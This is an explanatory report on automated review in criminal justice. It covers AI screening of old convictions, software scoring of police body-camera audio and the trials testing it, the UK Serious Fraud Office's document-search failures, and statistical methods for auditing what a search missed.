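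As of December 2026, no published account appears to describe an exoneration in 2025 or 2026 in which AI review found the decisive evidence. In Calicut's case, that evidence was the DNA and the detective's history, and neither report mentions AI. Another recent case, in Fulton County, Georgia, began when a prisoner named Powell wrote to the prosecutors. KRDO reports that the head of the review unit thought the file made it very clear that Powell was the person who had told the police what happened. The office then turned to DNA evidence.

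The strongest claim for software concerns Ian Schweitzer, who spent 25 years in prison for a murder in Hawaii before a judge dismissed his conviction in January 2023. Wilkins, in *Innovating for Innocence Part 2*, credits Relativity's review platform, RelativityOne, with helping Schweitzer's lawyers find critical evidence that led to the dismissal. A manager at the company told ABA Journal that the platform helped them sort through thousands of documents, including testimony about jailhouse informants, and build a timeline.

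The Innocence Project's *Ian Schweitzer Exonerated of Murder After 25 Years in Hawaii* (2023) explains that the judge relied on new DNA tests, which excluded Schweitzer and his co-defendants and pointed to a single unknown man. The lawyers also presented evidence that the state had used false informant testimony. The software may well have saved the lawyers a lot of time, but it would be misleading to say it freed Schweitzer.

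Exonerations take years, so a tool introduced in 2023 might have contributed to cases that are still in court. Lawyers also have little reason to tell a judge how they found a document.

### Screening 100,000 convictions

Suppose an AI reads the files of 100,000 convictions, and that official misconduct helped produce 1,000 of them. The AI flags 80% of those 1,000 cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

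| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not tainted | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags, about 14%, are correct. The tool wrongly flags a small share of the sound convictions, but sound convictions outnumber tainted ones 99 to 1.

The assumed 1% is only for illustration. Los Angeles has exonerated sixteen people from 2,262 requests, or 0.7%, and Cooley Law School credits its Innocence Project in Michigan with nine exonerations from more than 6,000 cases screened. But these figures include only proven claims among people who had asked for help, so the true share of tainted convictions could be much higher. Many tainted convictions are also of guilty people, so 800 correct flags would identify fewer than 800 innocent prisoners.

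Even with these errors, the tool would be useful. A team that investigates 150 cases a year, as the California Innocence Project did, would find one or two tainted convictions a year if it chose files at random and about 21 if it chose from the flagged files. Investigating every flagged file would take that team 38 years. A unit that handled three cases at a time and spent six months on each would need more than 900 years, and would find fewer than one tainted conviction a year.

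Small units therefore need a quick second check. Suppose a lawyer spends an hour on each flag, keeping 90% of the correct ones and rejecting 90% of the false ones. Checking all 5,750 flags would take about three years of full-time work. Of the 1,215 cases left, 720 (59%) would be tainted, but the lawyer would also have discarded 80 tainted cases.

Reducing false flags improves precision more than finding additional tainted cases does. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of sound convictions instead of 5%, the share of its flags that are correct would rise from 14% to 45%. If it instead found 95% of tainted cases but still wrongly flagged 5% of sound convictions, that share would rise only to 16%.

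A unit can also start with groups of cases where tainted convictions are more common, and links between cases can help it find them. Suppose a group of detectives with bad records produced 1,000 of the convictions, and 200 of these are tainted. The same tool would flag 160 of the tainted cases and 40 of the others, so 80% of its flags would be correct. But someone convicted through the work of a dishonest detective who hasn't been caught would wait longer for a review.

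The 200 tainted cases that the tool missed are a harder problem. They make up about one in every 470 of the 94,250 unflagged files, so a busy unit would have little reason to open any particular one. If the unit denied requests because a case had no flag, the people convicted in these 200 cases could end up worse off than without the tool.

A screening tool would be more likely to miss people whose files are handwritten, incomplete or still on paper, people who pleaded guilty before anyone built much of a file, and people whose witnesses received threats that nobody recorded. Kristian Lum, a statistician at the University of Chicago, told ABA Journal that organisations using generative AI should check that it isn't "missing whole categories of clients".

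A review unit can reduce the harm by reserving some investigator time for requests the tool did not flag, and by telling applicants when the tool could not read part of their file. It should also run the search again when better models become available, since rereading the files costs very little. To estimate how many tainted cases remain, someone has to read a random sample of the files the tool did not flag.

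## Checking police conduct on body-camera recordings

A body-worn camera records much of an encounter, whereas a case file contains only what somebody wrote down or collected. Some police departments now use software to analyse all their recordings, and researchers have tested the best-known product, Truleo, in randomised trials. The results suggest that Truleo can change how officers talk to people. But it mostly scores courtesy, and a polite officer can still make an unlawful stop, so the trials are much weaker evidence about whether officers follow the law.

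### How a recording becomes a score

Truleo analyses sound, not pictures. It works roughly like this:

1. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
2. The software separates the speakers, a step known as diarization, so that it can tell the officer's words from everyone else's.
3. It classifies what the officer said. According to The Denver Post's *Aurora police to use AI to review body camera footage*, it looks for keywords but also interprets meaning.
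4. It rates the encounter, for example as highly professional or substandard.
5. Supervisors receive the ratings and any flagged recordings, and can follow an officer's results over time.

In Police Magazine, the company says it counts empathy, gratitude, formal address such as "sir" or "ma'am", questions and explanations as professionalism. Swearing and insults count against an officer. Ian Adams, a University of South Carolina researcher who led the first trials, says in WBHM's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* that officers earn points for using more than 25 words to explain something.

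In Alameda, California, Truleo's software rated one traffic stop as highly professional because the officer quickly told the occupants why they were being pulled over. The police chief there uses the software to find officers who stay calm while someone swears at them, and sends those officers praise. In Arizona, the software itself emails officers after encounters it rates as highly professional or composed, the criminologist Michael White told Arnold Ventures.

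Mistakes in the first two steps affect all later steps. For the New York study of street stops, Voigt and colleagues used automatic transcripts from Axon, which runs the police department's video platform. The transcripts had about 31 errors per 100 words. The diarization error rate, which counts speech that the software misses, invents or attributes to the wrong person, was 0.706, where zero is perfect. The researchers had to train a separate model to pick out the officers. Truleo's transcripts may be better or worse, but any system that confuses speakers could attribute a bystander's swearing to an officer.

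Audio also doesn't capture what officers do silently, such as shoving someone or searching a pocket. General-purpose AI models have struggled to recognize officers' actions in video. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes a test in which 12 models had to identify whether an officer was running, handcuffing someone, drawing a weapon or giving medical help. On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, and the researchers did not test any commercial police product.

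Newer systems analyse picture and sound together. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes members of the Rochester police department in New York, gives a model both for each 30-second window of footage. When an officer asks about the footage, the system searches its stored descriptions for likely windows, then runs the model on the original footage again before citing it. The developers offer the code only to law-enforcement and public-safety agencies, so a defence lawyer could not check how it works.

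### Why legality is harder to judge

Suppose an officer stops a man walking home with a bag and says, "Good evening, sir. We've had some break-ins on this street, so I'm just talking to everybody who comes through here tonight, and I really appreciate your patience with us. Do you mind if I check your bag?" The officer addresses the man formally, explains the stop at length, thanks him and asks a question, so this would probably score well for courtesy.

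The stop looks much worse legally. American police need reasonable suspicion of a crime before they detain someone, and this officer has given no reason to suspect this man. If he is not free to leave, the stop may well be unlawful. Conversely, an officer who swears at a fleeing burglar might score very badly even though he has good grounds for the stop.

The request to check the bag is also a problem. Without a warrant or another legal basis, the officer needs the man's voluntary consent. New York's police manual suggests that officers tell the person they can search only with consent, check that the person understands, and then ask for permission. Voigt and colleagues looked for this kind of language in 1,770 encounters from 2023 in which officers had recorded that they asked for consent.

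| Wording in any recording of the encounter | Share of encounters |
|---|---|
| "Search" | 46.0% |
| "Can I check" or similar | 36.7% |
| "Do you understand?" or similar | 20.8% |
| "Do you mind" or similar | 16.8% |
| "Consent" | 12.7% |
| "Search", "consent" and "you understand" together | 3.2% |

Transcription errors must have hidden some of these words, but even after allowing generously for them, the researchers estimated that at least 75% of the encounters did not contain the word "consent". The true share of clear requests is probably lower than the table's figures, because people also use these words for other purposes. In an article for Vital City, the researchers report that they read a sample of the passages containing "search" or "consent" and found that fewer than half were requests to search.

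"Check" makes a search sound minor, and "do you mind" makes the answer ambiguous, since "no" could mean "go ahead" or "don't". Officers used "do you mind" in 20.6% of these encounters with Black civilians and 15.3% of those with everyone else. Software can find such phrases easily, but the phrases alone don't show whether consent was voluntary. Courts also consider how many officers were present, whether they blocked the person's path and whether they displayed weapons, and a transcript may not include any of this.

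Judging the grounds for a stop is even harder. Voigt and colleagues trained models on encounters that retired judges and the court monitor's team had assessed, then tested them on equal numbers of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time. The models distinguished stops from lesser encounters with 81.7% accuracy, but unlawful stops from lawful ones with only 71.6%.

In practice, unlawful stops are much less common than lawful ones. The monitor judged 9% of the stops it reviewed in the second quarter of 2025 to be unlawful. If the model were equally accurate on lawful and unlawful stops, then out of 1,000 stops it would flag about 64 of the 90 unlawful ones and about 258 of the 910 lawful ones. About one flag in five would be correct, roughly twice the success rate of selecting stops at random.

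The models make errors partly because an officer's suspicion often depends on what the officer saw before speaking, which the transcript contains only if somebody mentions it. The models instead pick up phrases that were more common in unlawful stops, such as "why you running" and "don't reach". An officer can say either during a lawful stop, so a high score is a reason to watch the recording, not a finding against the officer.

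The researchers argue in Vital City that reviewing the 1% of New York's recordings that the model ranks highest would probably uncover thousands of undocumented stops a month. Officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023, so 1% is about 3,900 a month. More than half of those videos would have to show an undocumented stop for the review to find even 2,000. In the monitor's sample, 36.3% of the videos in the highest-ranked quarter did. The share should be higher in the top 1%, but nobody has yet tried such a review across the whole department.

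Warnings before questioning seem easier to check. Under *Miranda v. Arizona*, officers must tell people in custody about their rights to silence and a lawyer before interrogating them. The wording is fairly standard, so software can find the warning and record when it was given. But a reviewer still has to decide whether the officer's remarks before the warning counted as interrogation and when custody began, since an ordinary street stop usually does not count as custody.

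Even accurate findings may have little effect on officers. In 2024 the New York department's own audit section identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches. Eight of these incidents led to formal discipline by a supervisor, and another 110 led to a negative comment in the department's feedback system.

### The trials in Aurora and Richland County

Evidence that AI review changes behaviour comes mainly from *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), published in the journal *Criminology*. It reports two randomised trials of Truleo, one with 220 police officers in Aurora, Colorado, and one with sheriff's deputies in Richland County, South Carolina. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder for them to choose the most favourable outcome afterwards.

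Unlike Richland County, Aurora had outside supervision of its police, under a consent decree (a legally binding reform agreement) that followed the 2019 death in custody of Elijah McClain, a 23-year-old Black man. The decree contained 70 requirements for the police and fire departments. Axios' *Aurora police struggle to overhaul problems* (2022) reports that an independent monitor found the city complying with only a quarter of them that spring.

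The software significantly reduced substandard professionalism among officers in Aurora and made highly professional encounters more common in Richland County. The researchers call the findings "mixed but positive" and think each agency's circumstances shaped the result.

Aurora's officers may have had more reason to avoid bad encounters than to seek praise, because a monitor was already watching the department. But a city police force and a county sheriff's office differ in many other ways, and comparing two agencies can't separate the effect of supervision from the effects of those differences. The software might also have affected both kinds of behaviour in both places, with only some of the changes large enough to detect.

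Press reports on Aurora were much more dramatic. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reported that profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among the 220 officers between July and December 2023. That figure comes from an executive summary that the newspaper obtained in 2024, about two years before the journal paper appeared, and is not the trial's estimate of Truleo's effect.

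A fall over time is different from a treatment effect. If incidents fell by 57% among officers with Truleo and by 30% among those without it, only the difference could be attributed to the software. A percentage can also make a small change look large. A drop from seven incidents per 1,000 encounters to three is a 57% reduction, but it means four fewer incidents per 1,000. Similarly, the summary's statement that Truleo "nearly doubled" highly professional behaviour in Richland County could describe a rise from 2% of encounters to 4% or from 30% to 60%.

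### The trial in Arizona

White and Aili Malm ran another randomised trial in two smaller Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, which together had just under 100 officers. For six months, some officers had Truleo and others did not. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* compares the groups on Truleo's professionalism ratings and on use of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations.

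Officers with Truleo were more likely to receive high professionalism ratings in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that pooled the two departments, but those results depended on whether the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The study's research summary gives no result for complaints.

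The correction matters because a study with many outcomes will often find something by luck. Six outcomes in two departments make 12 comparisons. If Truleo had no effect at all, and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

The result in Apache Junction is encouraging, but the department is small, so a few incidents could make a large difference. Small numbers can also make a real benefit hard to detect. Officers in the two groups worked alongside each other, so those without Truleo could have learned from colleagues what it rewarded, which would have made the groups more alike.

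The study's conclusion that Truleo "may hold promise" and should be studied in other places is a reasonable reading of the results. A department that bought the software expecting less use of force would be relying on a single finding from a small town.

### Do the scores match what people see?

An AI score that stands in for human judgment should at least agree with people who watch the same recordings. *Artificial intelligence in police research* tested this with TrustStat, a competing product from Polis Solutions that analyses both speech and video. In an earlier trial in Virginia Beach, some officers received de-escalation training immediately and others a year later. Trained observers then watched hundreds of clips and recorded specific behaviour, such as whether an officer repeated commands.

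TrustStat scored the same footage without information about who had received the training. The table gives the correlations between its scores and the observers' records. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and zero means none.

| What observers recorded | AI score for respect | AI score for calm | AI score for tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated commands | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
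| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Tried to start a conversation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

These relationships are modest. Squaring −0.38 gives about 0.14, so repeated commands account for about 14% of the variation in the scores for respect. Some disagreement is natural, because the observers recorded particular actions while TrustStat rated general impressions. But TrustStat's "clarity" score had a misleading name. It rose when officers gave more commands and fell when observers noted empathy, so a supervisor who took a high score as a good sign could reward officers for being bossy.

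Both methods showed that the training had improved how officers communicated, but they differed on what had improved. The observers found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation and less likely to repeat commands, with a marginal increase in empathy. TrustStat showed no significant difference on these measures, but gave trained officers higher scores for respect, calm and tone. Either method would give a police chief the same answer about whether to keep the training, but identifying which officers keep repeating commands would still require watching the recordings.

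Polis Solutions also designed the training, and it refused to explain how TrustStat calculates its scores, citing trade secrets. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the software gives higher scores for the habits of speech the company's trainers teach. Academics who build their own models have a similar worry about commercial ones. Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach* reports that Nicholas Camp, one of the New York researchers, is wary of commercial models' output because users cannot inspect how the models work.

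A second comparison is only weak evidence that the TrustStat software agrees with human raters. For *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026), a study funded by the US government, 66 community members, academics and police supervisors rated ten videos from Dallas. The median ratings of the three groups ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's was 89.49, with no statistically significant difference. But similar medians do not show that the software agreed with people about any particular video. A program that gave every video a score of 90 would have done just as well on this test. Ten videos are also too few to establish agreement. Polis Solutions, one of the partners in the study, developed TrustStat during the project.

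Neither study tested Truleo. The civil liberties evaluation *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* recommends independently testing the benefits that such companies claim.

### Learning the software's vocabulary

A more basic weakness of the professionalism results is that Truleo both gave officers feedback and produced the ratings used to measure their improvement. An officer who learned what Truleo rewards could therefore raise the ratings without treating anyone better. Adams told WBHM that some officers admitted to deliberately following Truleo's rules. White found that officers in Arizona were also "acutely aware" of what to say to earn an email of praise.

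Adams asks whether it matters if officers change what they say but not their attitudes. Often it doesn't, because a driver benefits from hearing the reason for a stop, and from not being insulted, even if the officer acts this way only because software reviews the recording. White regards the extra explanations as an important change in behaviour because better communication may keep encounters from escalating.

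Research on traffic stops offers some support for this. Researchers led by the Stanford psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt examined the first 45 words officers spoke in 577 stops of Black drivers. Stops were more likely to end in a search, handcuffing or arrest if the officer began with orders and gave no reason for the stop. However, officers who already expected trouble may have been more likely to begin with orders, so the finding does not prove that an explanation would have changed the outcome.

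An officer's score can rise without any improvement in conduct. "You were doing 50 in a 35 zone, so I need your licence and registration" is a good explanation in 15 words. Padding it to 26 might earn points but would tell the driver nothing new. The reduction in Aurora is probably more meaningful than the improvement in Richland County, because swearing and insults are themselves the behaviour that a department wants to stop, while long explanations and the word "sir" are only signs of good treatment. Even in Aurora, researchers would need to check that officers had not kept their worst language off the recordings.

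An outcome that Truleo does not score would be better evidence. The best one so far is use of force in Arizona, which fell, but the result is fragile. Force figures also usually depend on officers' own reports. Complaints come from the public, but they are rare, and many people who are treated badly never complain.

Researchers could instead ask trained observers to watch a random sample of recordings from both groups, without knowing which officers had Truleo. Retired judges could review the same sample for unlawful stops and searches, as they did in New York. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either test for Truleo. The existing trials provide reasonable evidence that officers changed their language, weak evidence that they used less force, and no evidence that they made fewer unlawful stops.

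Research in Oakland, California, came closer to keeping the measurement of officers' conduct separate from the effort to improve it. Eberhardt's team asked people to rate how respectful officers' words were, then trained a model on those ratings. The researchers later compared 313 traffic stops made before a training course with 302 made after it. After the course, officers were more likely to give a reason for the stop, offer reassurance and express concern for drivers' safety. Officers did not receive scores from the model while on patrol, so they had less reason to tailor their words to it. But the separation was incomplete, because the team had used the same model to choose examples for the course. A comparison of stops before and after training is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

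### How Aurora let its contract lapse

Aurora bought Truleo as a "virtual sergeant" that could review every minute of its officers' footage. The city council approved the $250,000 contract, although The Denver Gazette's *Aurora looks to AI to monitor police behavior* reports that one member questioned city staff about it. The interim police chief, Art Acevedo, who had previously worked for Truleo, strongly supported the technology. He told CBS News that the discussions had begun before he arrived.

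The city bought the software before anyone had tested it in a trial, and chose not to renew the one-year contract when it ended in March 2024. The Denver Post obtained the trial's first results only months later, and the journal paper followed in 2026, so the lapse is not a sign that the trial had failed.

Observers could also have compared recordings from before and after the contract ended in March to see whether officers went back to their old language once the software stopped scoring them. Such a study has to be planned early, because most American departments delete recordings after 90 days unless they are part of an investigation, according to a police research group that Princeton Engineering cites.

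## Measuring what the audit missed

Counting the useful documents a search missed is much harder than counting the documents it returned, and prosecutors may not find out that it missed any until a prosecution is well under way. This happened twice at the UK's Serious Fraud Office, which for years searched its case files with a program called Autonomy Introspect. Punctuation marks caused the first problem, and zipped folders caused the second.

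### A search that missed "bribe."

When the Office set up Autonomy in 2009, it configured the program to treat certain punctuation marks as part of the word next to them. A search for "bribe" therefore did not match "bribe." at the end of a sentence. Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, a defence lawyer who has used many such programs, writes in the Law Gazette that he has never come across another set up this way.

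In reply to a freedom of information request, the Serious Fraud Office (2025) listed the six characters that caused the problem: the full stop, colon, forward slash, percentage symbol, at sign and pound sign. Autonomy missed a document only if every appearance of the search word had one of these attached. The search would find a long report on bribery, which would probably use the word at least once in the middle of a sentence, but would miss a one-line message that used the word only before a full stop.

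Staff could avoid the problem by searching for "bribe*", where the asterisk stood for zero or more characters. They could also use a question mark, which stood for exactly one character and matched all six except the colon. The Office says its training covered this, but that the teams in two unrelated cases did not know about it.

Houssemayne du Boulay learned of the fault while defending Richard Morris, the former chief executive of the security company G4S in the UK and Ireland, against fraud allegations. In the summer of 2022, the Office wrote that it had originally missed a key document supporting Morris's defence "because of the punctuation". It had also invited the defence to propose search terms but had not mentioned the punctuation rule, so those searches had the same gap. In 2023 the Office offered no evidence, which ended the prosecution.

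### The review of 66 past cases

In February 2025 the Office's interim director of legal services, Wagstaff, in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*, reported that it was checking old cases for the same fault. It eventually identified 66 that had used Autonomy and ended in convictions. The review had three stages:

1. A reviewer read the records of how the case team had searched for material to disclose. If these mentioned the punctuation rule or the written guidance on Autonomy, the reviewer would usually close the case. If they were inconclusive but listed the search terms, the reviewer checked whether the terms allowed for punctuation.
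2. If the answer was still unclear, the reviewer looked for other documents from the time and, where possible, spoke to staff who had stayed at the Office.
3. If the team had not known about the rule, or nobody could tell, a senior lawyer decided whether further enquiries had a real prospect of affecting the safety of a conviction. Those enquiries could include running some of the searches again with corrected terms.

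A case could therefore pass the review without anyone repeating a search. By mid-2025 the Office had repeated searches in four cases, all of which had led to prison sentences. In a second reply, the Serious Fraud Office (2025) said that repeating the searches with corrected terms had turned up 23,648 additional items across the four. Its reviewers found nothing that might cast doubt on a conviction, and the Office had not disclosed additional documents to the defence in any of the four cases.

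Recall cannot be calculated from the 23,648 items, because the Office did not say how many items the original searches had returned or how many of the new ones were relevant. But the items show that the fault could hide thousands of documents in a case.

By February 2026 only three of the 66 cases remained. Luxton (2026), the Office's director of operations, wrote in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that it had found no material casting doubt on the safety of any past conviction. Houssemayne du Boulay objected that it was unclear in how many of these cases the Office had repeated its searches. He told Maria Shahid, also writing in the Law Gazette, that the Office had resisted repeating them in the reviews he knew about. The Office replied that it had corrected the terms wherever it had needed to repeat searches. Luxton's update does not give the number of repeated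 searches.

The Office also applied a narrower test than the one for disclosure before trial. Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision, *Nunn*, prosecutors must disclose new material after a conviction if it might give arguable grounds for calling the conviction unsafe. A document that would have helped the defence at trial does not necessarily meet this test.

The difference mattered in a case in March 2026. *SFO Backs Conviction After Finding Undisclosed Material* (Crosby, 2026) reported that the Serious Fraud Office had found material it should have disclosed to a defendant before trial, but that the Office said the material did not undermine the conviction. *UK fraud agency defends cases after evidence doubts linked to software* (Coyle, 2026) cited reports that a convicted person could use evidence from the review in an appeal.

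The Office could therefore report that it found no unsafe conviction even if its search missed evidence the defence should have had. The Office alone also decides whether the material matters, although a defendant who disagrees can go to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

### The files that nobody opened

In late November 2025 the Office discovered the second problem, in a bribery case. The Office had accused two former executives of London Mining, Graeme Hossie and Rachel Rhodes, and a consultant, Ariel Armon, of conspiring to pay a public official in Sierra Leone. The case data included more than 40 container files, such as zipped folders and Outlook mailboxes, that Autonomy had failed to process. Staff had left them untouched for years.

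The containers held about 600,000 items. Many were new to the case, according to Houssemayne du Boulay, who represented Armon. Spotlight on Corruption reports that 19,000 items needed review for disclosure. That is about 3% of the total, but still a lot to read shortly before a trial.

Changing software had not solved the problem. The Serious Fraud Office (2026) lists London Mining among the cases it moved from Autonomy to its newer system, OpenText Axcelerate, and dates the transfer to December 2022. Nobody noticed the unopened containers for almost three years after that. In the meantime, in April 2024, inspectors praised the Office for a "robust system with sufficient checks" on disclosure.

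The Office told the court that it could not be ready for trial, and on February 12, 2026, it offered no evidence against the three defendants. A spokesperson told the Law Gazette that, as well as the missing items, the Office had considered delays to the trial, difficulties obtaining material and problems with witness evidence.

On the same day, Luxton announced that the container problem might have affected about 20 past cases. The Office had already resolved one and found no sign that anything had been missed. The Serious Fraud Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), published in July, repeated that the earlier review had found no material casting doubt on a conviction, and said the separate review of 20 cases had begun. As of December 2026, the Office does not appear to have published the second review's results.

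The government's prosecution inspectorate, HMCPSI, brought forward a follow-up inspection after the London Mining case collapsed. It planned to interview staff and look at parts of the Office's handbook, but not to examine any case files (HMCPSI, 2026). Inspectors can learn from interviews whether the Office has a procedure for checking its searches, but not how many documents those searches missed.

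Houssemayne du Boulay thinks the Office is blaming old software for its own failure to tell people about the punctuation rule and to reprocess the containers. He wants outsiders to check its work. Since 2023, a statutory code has applied to organisations that extract and process digital evidence for criminal cases, and they show that they comply through external accreditation. He writes that dozens of police forces and other agencies have this accreditation, but the Office does not.

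The Office told Shahid that it was making progress towards accreditation, which is site-specific and so has to wait until it moves to new premises. The move is expected at the end of 2026, according to the annual report. Houssemayne du Boulay has an obvious interest as a defence lawyer, but the request is reasonable. An accredited office could still run a poor search in a particular case, so the Office would also need to test the search itself.

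### Three places to lose a document

The container files and the punctuation rule need different tests. Neither problem involved a machine-learning classifier, which would give an office that uses one a third way to miss documents.

| How the search misses the document | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The document never enters the system | London Mining's unopened containers | Reconcile the files collected with the files in the system |
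| The document is in the system, but the search cannot match it | A search for "bribe" misses "bribe." | Plant documents with known contents and search for them |
| The classifier can read the document but ranks it too low | An alibi email that looks nothing like the incriminating emails | Read an elusion sample, a random sample of the documents the tool did not flag |

A better AI would mostly help with the last of these. A language model that reads every document in the system will not miss one because of a full stop, but it cannot read an email in a folder nobody has opened. It may also perform worse if the system has damaged the text. Axcelerate had a fault that changed how some words appeared in the documents loaded into it. Wagstaff reported in February 2025 that staff had found the fault and corrected it after some months of work.

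An office should check the file counts first, because the other two tests can miss documents that are not in the system. If the Office had read a random sample of the unflagged documents in London Mining, it could not have found any of the 600,000 items, because none of them was in the system.

### Counting the files

Suppose investigators copy a laptop that holds 400,000 ordinary files and 40 zipped folders containing another 600,000 files. The search system lists 400,040 items. That count matches the laptop's directory, but it leaves out the files inside the zipped folders, which are 60% of the documents.

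The auditor therefore has to open the containers with a second program, including any containers inside other containers, and count what they hold. Every file should then be in one of these groups:

- searchable;
- removed as a duplicate;
- set aside as legally privileged, meaning a confidential communication with a lawyer;
- damaged, encrypted or otherwise impossible to open.

If the groups do not add up to the number of files collected, something has gone missing. The count also has to start with the original devices, because comparing the old system with the new one when a case moves between them would not reveal a container that neither had opened.

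Privileged files could make it difficult to count what an audit missed at the Serious Fraud Office. Law360's *Watchdog Says SFO Can't Reliably Track Privileged Materials* reports that an oversight body called the lack of a reliable tracking system a "significant risk" to the Office's cases. An office that does not know which files it has set aside cannot tell whether a missing email is privileged or lost.

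Even when the totals match, the search may not be able to read every file. A scanned letter counts as one item even if the text-recognition software turned it into nonsense, so the auditor should also list items with little or no readable text. The count also leaves out anything that investigators never collected. In Eric Robinson's case in Los Angeles, the police kept what they knew about the real shooter from the prosecution, so an auditor could have accounted for every file in the prosecutor's system without finding that information.

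### Planting documents

To find out whether a search can match the documents it should, an auditor can add some whose contents are already known. The test could work like this:

1. Lawyers write documents that would help the defence, or take real ones from closed cases.
2. A technician adds them to a copy of the seized data, before the system processes it. Some go inside zipped folders and mailboxes.
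3. Staff who do not know what was planted run the search in the usual way.
4. The auditor counts how many of the planted documents the search found, and works out what happened to the rest.
5. The technician deletes the test copy, so that no invented evidence can reach a real case.

One document containing only the sentence "I have paid a bribe." would have exposed the punctuation fault in 2009. The program applied its rule every time, so the auditor needed only one example that triggered the rule rather than a large sample. A test email in each common type of container could also have shown whether Autonomy was opening them.

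Planting also gives a much stronger result than random sampling for the same effort. If a search would find 95% of documents of a certain kind, the chance that it finds all of 59 planted ones is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

If an auditor plants 59 documents and the search finds them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the search finds at least 95% of documents like those.

Planting documents shows only how well a search finds documents like those planted. A lawyer testing a search in the invented pharmacy case might plant typed memos saying that the eyewitness, Hale, can no longer identify the robber. The detective's real note was handwritten and said only that Hale was "less sure of the face", so a search could find every planted memo and still miss every note like it.

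Real documents from closed cases are less artificial, but they are also biased, because they include only the ones somebody managed to find. The auditor should deliberately include difficult examples, such as slang, spelling mistakes, bad scans and messages that make sense only alongside another document.

Planted documents can also make a learning system look better than it is. If one lawyer writes all 59 in a similar style, and a reviewer labels the first one helpful, the software will move the other 58 up its ranking. To avoid this, the auditor can plant documents that differ from one another, or score them with a classifier that has finished training.

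### Reading a random sample of the rest

The auditor uses the number of helpful documents in an elusion sample to estimate how many the audit missed, without relying on anyone's guess about what helpful evidence looks like. This works well when helpful documents are common, but badly when they are rare.

Suppose a file has 1,000,000 documents, of which 200 would help the defence. The tool flags 5,000, and 150 of those are helpful. Its recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and its precision is 150 out of 5,000, or 3%. The other 50 helpful documents are among the 995,000 it did not flag.

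The auditor knows about the 150 helpful documents the audit found but not the 50 it missed. Reading 3,000 unflagged documents at random would take about 50 hours at one minute each and turn up an average of 0.15 helpful documents, with an 86% chance of finding none.

To see what a clean sample proves, let p be the share of unflagged documents that are helpful. The chance of drawing n documents and finding no helpful ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that the auditor cannot reasonably rule out, which is roughly 3/n. With 3,000 documents,

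p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

That sounds tiny, but 0.1% of 995,000 is 995 documents. The tool found 150, so its recall could be as low as

150 / (150 + 995) ≈ 13%.

A bigger sample gives a better guarantee, but the reading time soon adds up.

| Documents read, none helpful | Helpful documents that could remain | Lowest plausible recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 995 | 13% | 50 hours |
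| 10,000 | 299 | 33% | 167 hours |
| 30,000 | 100 | 60% | 500 hours |
| 60,000 | 50 | 75% | 1,000 hours |

Even reading 60,000 documents probably won't produce the result in the last row. If the tool has missed 50 documents, a sample of that size will contain about three of them on average and has only about a 5% chance of containing none. With three in the sample, the upper limit rises to about 129 missed documents and the lowest plausible recall falls to 54%, although the true recall is 75%. A sample of 60,000 is likely to contain no missed documents, and so show that at most 50 are missing, only if the tool has missed far fewer than 50.

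Readers also make mistakes. In the opioid-industry test, contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents an expert considered relevant. If the people reading a clean sample of 3,000 missed helpful documents at the same rate, as many as 1,500 could remain, and recall could be as low as 9%.

An office could still make the original result look very good by announcing that at least 99.9% of the documents it left out were of no use to the defence. A tool that flagged nothing would score even higher on this measure, at 99.98%, while leaving out all 200 helpful documents in the million. Courts and defence lawyers should therefore ask for the estimate of recall, with its lower limit, as well as the share of unflagged documents that were helpful.

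In a civil lawsuit, the same amount of reading can be enough. Suppose 100,000 of the million documents are relevant, and the tool flags 150,000 documents, including 90,000 of the relevant ones. A random sample of 3,000 from the remaining 850,000 will contain about 35 relevant documents. From this the auditor can estimate that recall is between about 87% and 93%. An office that uses the civil procedure and its usual sample size in a criminal case will get far less assurance.

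### Looking where the evidence is likely to be

The auditor can learn more from the same 50 hours by choosing where to read. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged documents are detectives' notes or messages that mention a prosecution witness, and they include 40 of the 50 helpful documents the tool missed. A random sample of 3,000 from this group will contain about 12 helpful documents, around 80 times as many as an equal sample from all the unflagged documents.

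From those 12, the auditor can estimate that the group contains about 40. The tool's recall can then be no higher than about

150 / (150 + 40) ≈ 79%.

This is an estimated ceiling, whereas a random sample that turns up no helpful documents gives a floor. The ceiling could persuade a judge that the prosecution needs to search again. But a targeted sample with no helpful documents could not show that the search was good, because nobody has read the other 985,000 documents. Even if the auditor moved 1,000 of the 3,000 readings to that larger group and found nothing, almost 3,000 helpful documents could still be there.

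Applying the targeted result to the whole file would be just as wrong. Twelve helpful documents in 3,000 is 0.4%, which would imply about 4,000 missed documents among the 995,000, when the real number is 50. The auditor has to estimate each group separately and then add the estimates.

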